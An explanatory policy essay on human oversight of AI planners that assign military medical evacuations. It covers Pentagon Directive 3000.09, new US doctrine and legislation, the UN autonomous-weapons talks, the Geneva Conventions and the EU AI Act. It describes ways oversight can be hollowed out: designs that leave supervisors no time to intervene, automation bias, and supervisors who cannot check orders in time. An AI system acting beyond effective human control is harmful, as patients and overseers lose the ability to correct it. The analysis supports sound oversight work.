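If each member of a six-person team took one minute to argue about a patient, the team would use up a five-minute intervention window before reaching a decision. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) distinguishes making a choice from choosing how to make it, such as by following a rule or delegating. People often choose the method beforehand so that they have less to think about at the time. A command team should likewise agree in advance on how it will make triage decisions.

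The measuring part of In the Moment could help even a team that never wanted a personalised machine. Before deployment, every member could work through the same scenarios. Where they chose different patients, the surgeon would hear the arguments and choose a rule. The rule might rank patients by urgency, then by expected gain from treatment, and then by waiting time if their expected gains are within five percentage points of each other. Under the rule, the machine would also ignore a patient's unit and any blame the patient bore for the attack. The surgeon would sign and date the rule, and the team would check that the machine followed it on the same scenarios.

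The supervisor could then concentrate on facts during the emergency. If the machine puts patient B ahead of patient A and the officer knows that A has started bleeding again, the officer should enter that and change the order. If the officer thinks that younger patients should go first, the recorded rule stands until the next review. If the rule produces a result that nobody foresaw, the surgeon could change the rule on the spot, but would have to record the reason and apply the new rule to everyone still waiting.

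## What do laws and military rules require of the human?

A brigade surgeon who signed such a rule would be going beyond what the main US policy on military autonomy requires. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires weapon designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover medical software such as planning software that assigns medevac helicopters, even though a bad assignment can kill a patient.

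Other rules still apply to evacuation. For example, a commander has to authorise the launch, and medical staff follow doctrine on precedence. But these rules were written for people making the assignments, so they don't specify how closely anyone must watch software that makes them. Armed forces have thought much more carefully about supervising weapons, and some of their weapons rules would suit planning software well.

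### How the Pentagon classifies weapons

The directive's three categories depend mainly on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone activates it. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets operators stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

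Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with in-the-loop control and operator-supervised weapons with on-the-loop control. The match is imperfect because a missile counts as semi-autonomous if an operator chose its target, even if nobody can call it back. The article also describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered and the drones hunt them one by one, it is unclear whether a person still selected the targets.

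The same weapon can fall into different categories depending on how its users operate it. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, an operator still had to approve each attack. An army could buy one planner, require approval for every order on quiet days and let it act by itself during an offensive. A rule that covered only the product would not govern that choice.

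Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service. Operator-supervised weapons can skip this review if they defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships, or deployed drones, and target objects instead of people. For bases and crewed vehicles, the exemption covers attacks that are too fast or too numerous. The exemption is reasonable because waiting for approval during a missile attack could kill everyone on the base. But it covers some of the weapons that give operators the least time to intervene, such as the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons must still pass testing and go through the ordinary procurement process.

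The directive doesn't require anyone to watch an autonomous weapon throughout its mission. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person could assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. A human could therefore exercise "appropriate" judgment before deployment and be out of the loop when the weapon fires.

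NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who said that, under the Pentagon's directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", but the directive's 2023 text does not require this.

Its rules for screens and controls are more specific, and an army could copy them into a contract for an evacuation planner. Trained operators must be able to tell which actions they must perform and which the system will. They also need feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Labels showing which orders are waiting for approval would meet the first requirement.

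Another rule would transfer badly to medical evacuation. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the attack or ask an operator before continuing. Ending an attack usually leaves things as they were. A helicopter carrying a bleeding patient has no equivalent option, because landing or turning back can be as dangerous as flying on.

### New doctrine and a missing revision

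In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report in June. The doctrine describes current systems as ones where a human initiates actions, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is on-the-loop control. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

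These passages come from a chapter on the future of targeting, so they describe how the Pentagon expects targeting to develop but don't authorise any particular weapon. The same document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September, 90 days, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No revised text appears to have become public by early December. Shortly before the UN conference in November, Outlook India was still describing US policy in terms of the existing directive.

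The Pentagon may have met the deadline without publishing the revision, since it also kept the targeting doctrine out of public view. Congress may know more, because existing law requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The Pentagon must also notify the committees within 30 days of waiving the directive for a weapon. Until a new text appears, nobody outside government can say what the revision requires, or whether it still excludes unarmed systems.

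Senator Ruben Gallego worried about the short deadline from the start. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked how the new version would prevent them. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the nine-country survey on automation bias and earlier worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that the current version can adapt to new technology and that he trusts the military to put reliability first. The Patriot accidents partly support Gallego's concern, because they happened even though the Army surely wanted a reliable weapon.

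The memorandum itself matters more for evacuation than the directive. It covers all the AI that national security agencies adopt, whether armed or not, and requires it to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An Army medevac planner would have to meet this requirement, which is close to on-the-loop control. But the memorandum sets no time limit, so correcting a faulty casualty forecast the next morning would still count as corrective action, even if it came too late to help the previous day's patients.

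### What Congress may add

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define the phrase. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to let operators supervise and intervene, allow manual control as a fail-safe, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban using AI to apply lethal force without such judgment.

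The committee would also create a repository of failures and near misses. A similar one for medevac would be valuable because when an officer recalls a helicopter in time, nobody gets hurt, and without a report the planner's developers may never learn about the error.

Some proposals cover more than weapons. A U.S. Senate (2026) draft bill published by Chris Coons would require the Pentagon to classify any AI capability it uses by the human judgment needed to limit risks to the lives of its personnel and to civilians. This would include an AI evacuation planner. The committee's text largely follows the bill that Coons introduced with Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, so the final law might also cover such planners.

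The qualifications in these bills could weaken them a lot. U.S. Senate bill S. 4682 requires supervision and a way to intervene "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". These qualifications make sense for a missile in its last second of flight, but a manufacturer could also build a system that leaves no time to intervene and then argue that its design makes intervention inappropriate.

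None of this is law yet. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its version of the bill in July, while the Senate committee's version did not get enough votes to reach the floor. Staff were still negotiating a compromise in mid-November. If Congress doesn't enact the bill by 3 January 2027, it expires. Reed is in line to chair the committee after that, so the provisions could return.

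### The UN talks and meaningful human control

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 and, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although the experts may recommend one.

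Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) attributes the weak result to Russian opposition and notes that some observers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. Such talks could move faster, but the main military powers would probably not take part. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which governments negotiated outside the convention.

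The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. In 2021 it proposed that these restrictions include limits on where and for how long a weapon operates, and human supervision that allows people to intervene and switch it off in time. The committee would therefore accept on-the-loop control for some weapons if the supervisors could intervene in time.

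Governments differ on how to describe the human's role. China's defence ministry said in March that weapons must remain under human control, and Israel says its analysts identify targets and its officers approve them. India wants to regulate the use and effects of autonomous weapons without banning military AI outright. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, the US told the UN in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. Many campaigners want meaningful human control instead.

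A good argument for the American position is that a crew defending a ship against missiles can't examine each one as a lawyer would examine a planned air strike. But the people using the weapon decide what is appropriate, so they can hardly ever break the rule. Meaningful human control has no agreed legal definition either, but it lets a reviewer check the person's knowledge, time and power.

These standards could lead to opposite conclusions about the same evacuation. Suppose one officer supervises 27 orders an hour and, as in the earlier queueing example, finishes checking 78% of them too late. A commander could argue that the decision to switch on the planner was the human judgment the American standard requires, but under the stricter standard, the officer lacked the time to control most of those orders. Neither standard binds an evacuation planner, since the UN talks concern weapons,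 but a government writing rules for medical software would face the same choice.

### When does an uncrewed aircraft count as medical?

The First Geneva Convention of 1949 requires armies to search for and collect the wounded "without delay". It also protects aircraft used only to move patients, medical staff and medical equipment. The enemy may not attack such an aircraft while it flies at heights, at times and on routes that both sides have agreed.

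The 1977 Additional Protocol I, which the United States has not ratified, relaxes this. A medical aircraft flying over territory its own side controls is protected without any agreement. Near the front, it flies at its own risk unless the two sides have agreed, but enemy troops who recognise it as medical must still not fire on it.

Neither treaty requires a pilot or a medic on board. The Protocol defines a medical aircraft as one that does only medical work and is controlled by a competent authority of one side. An uncrewed helicopter can probably qualify, even temporarily, as long as it does no other work during that time. A cargo aircraft that delivered ammunition in the morning could become a medical aircraft in the afternoon. If it carried ammunition forward and wounded soldiers back on the same trip, it would have no protection on the way out and a doubtful claim to protection on the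 way back.

Other conditions are harder for software to meet:

- **Agreed routes.** A planner that changes the route to save four minutes may take the helicopter outside the agreement that protects it. The planner should treat the agreed route as a hard limit, and any change should need human approval.
- **Orders to land.** A medical aircraft must obey an enemy order to land for inspection. An aircraft that has lost its link and continues to the hospital may never receive the order, or may have no way of recognising it.
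- **Cameras.** The Protocol forbids medical aircraft to collect or transmit intelligence but allows equipment used only for navigation, communication or identification. A self-flying helicopter needs cameras to land, so its operators must keep the pictures away from the intelligence staff.

The enemy also has to believe that the aircraft is medical. Soldiers who have learned to fear drones may shoot at an uncrewed helicopter despite its medical markings, and the waits in Ukraine suggest that legal protection helps little where this happens. If protection is unlikely to work, an army may prefer an unmarked aircraft that can change its route freely. The wounded on board would still be protected as individuals, but the aircraft could be a lawful target.

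### Civil dispatch under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes as high-risk any AI system meant to dispatch emergency services, set priorities for dispatching them, or triage emergency patients. A planner that assigned civilian air ambulances would fall into this class.

Article 14 of the Act requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The article doesn't require anyone to approve each dispatch, so on-the-loop control can comply. This omission appears deliberate, because the Act does require two people to confirm a match in most uses of remote biometric identification.

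The article also requires a design that helps supervisors stay aware of automation bias. But awareness may do little to reduce the bias, since many people in Skitka's cockpit experiment trusted the computer over gauges they knew to be reliable.

The organisation using the system must also choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. An ambulance service that assigned an untrained clerk to supervise the system would break the law even if the manufacturer had met all its own obligations. The Act sets no numerical limit on the orders one person may supervise, so a regulator would have to decide whether a trained but busy dispatcher still provides effective oversight.

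These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes dispatch and triage. The later date would probably cover software that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

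The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so these duties don't apply to a European army's medevac planner. But the Act would apply if the army lent the planner, even temporarily, to a civilian ambulance service after an earthquake. An army that expects to help in disasters would be wise to meet the civilian requirements from the start, because it can't add logs and a proper stop function at short notice.

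### How the requirements compare

None of these rules requires a person to approve every action. The table compares what the US and EU rules require instead.

| Rule | Covers an army evacuation planner? | Ability to intervene | Knowledge and competence | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No | Operators can switch functions off; supervised weapons allow them to stop an attack | Trained operators and understandable displays | Auditable technology and data sources |
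| June 2026 memorandum | Yes | Monitoring and corrective action | Training for relevant staff | Left to later policy |
| Senate committee's draft bill | Possibly | Intervention, termination and manual fallback | Adequate monitoring data for the operator | Target-selection data and logic; incidents and near misses |
| EU AI Act | No, but it covers civil use | Override, reverse and stop | Trained supervisors with authority, and awareness of automation bias | Automatic logs for at least six months |

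The EU's rules are the most complete, because they place duties on both the manufacturer and the organisation that staffs the control room. But no rule in the table limits how many decisions one person may supervise or sets a minimum time for them to intervene. The owner of a system could therefore claim to comply even if its supervisor had a working stop button but only ten seconds to use it.

### Who answers for a death?

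Suppose a planner sends a helicopter to a hospital whose surgeons are all busy. The officer on duty has nine other orders to check and never opens this one. The patient dies waiting for an operation, though a phone call to the hospital would have revealed the problem.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the department holds the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, responsible for the lawful use of AI. That position doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between an operator and the commander who assigned them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* likewise interprets the June memorandum as placing accountability within the chain of command. The memorandum's accountability clause concerns free speech, surveillance and privacy, so it gives little guidance on who is accountable for a medical death.

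For weapons, the Senate committee adopted a measure from Senator Mark Kelly meant to require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that Congress was responding to a fear that civilians would die without any clear human decision-maker. The evacuation example has a named officer, but that officer never made the decision.

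US military law can punish an officer for neglecting a duty, but only if a prosecutor shows that the officer could reasonably have performed it. An officer given too many orders to handle in the time available has a strong defence. The commander who approved the staffing is more to blame, but the international law of command responsibility covers war crimes by subordinates, not honest dispatching mistakes. The most likely result is an internal investigation that ends in a reprimand or a new procedure.

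The family would find it hard to sue. Under *Feres v. United States*, a 1950 Supreme Court decision, US service members and their families generally can't claim damages from the government for injuries connected with military service. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned behind an escape hatch that opened outwards, the court also protected contractors. A company is usually not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of known dangers. The June memorandum strengthens the supplier's position in one way, because a company that can't change military software without government approval is hard to hold responsible for a repair that the government delayed.

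A European civilian's family would have more options. Once the high-risk duties apply, the manufacturer would have to report a death caused by the system to the authorities. The EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product and cover products sold from 9 December 2026. Compensation for harm caused by an understaffed control room would still depend on national law.

Because the law leaves so much open, the officer at the screen can easily end up with the blame. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. A fairer rule would hold people responsible for what they could have prevented. The officer would answer for an order they had time to check but didn't. The commander would answer for letting the planner issue more orders than the team could check, and the developer for a screen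 that hid the age of the hospital's data.

To apply this rule, an investigator would need a log of when the order appeared, when its intervention window closed, whether anyone opened the order, how old the hospital data was and how many other orders were waiting. The log should also include the name of whoever authorised the planner to act without approval, and the hourly limit they set on orders. If the planner was issuing 27 orders an hour under a limit of 12, the investigator should start with whoever allowed it to continue.
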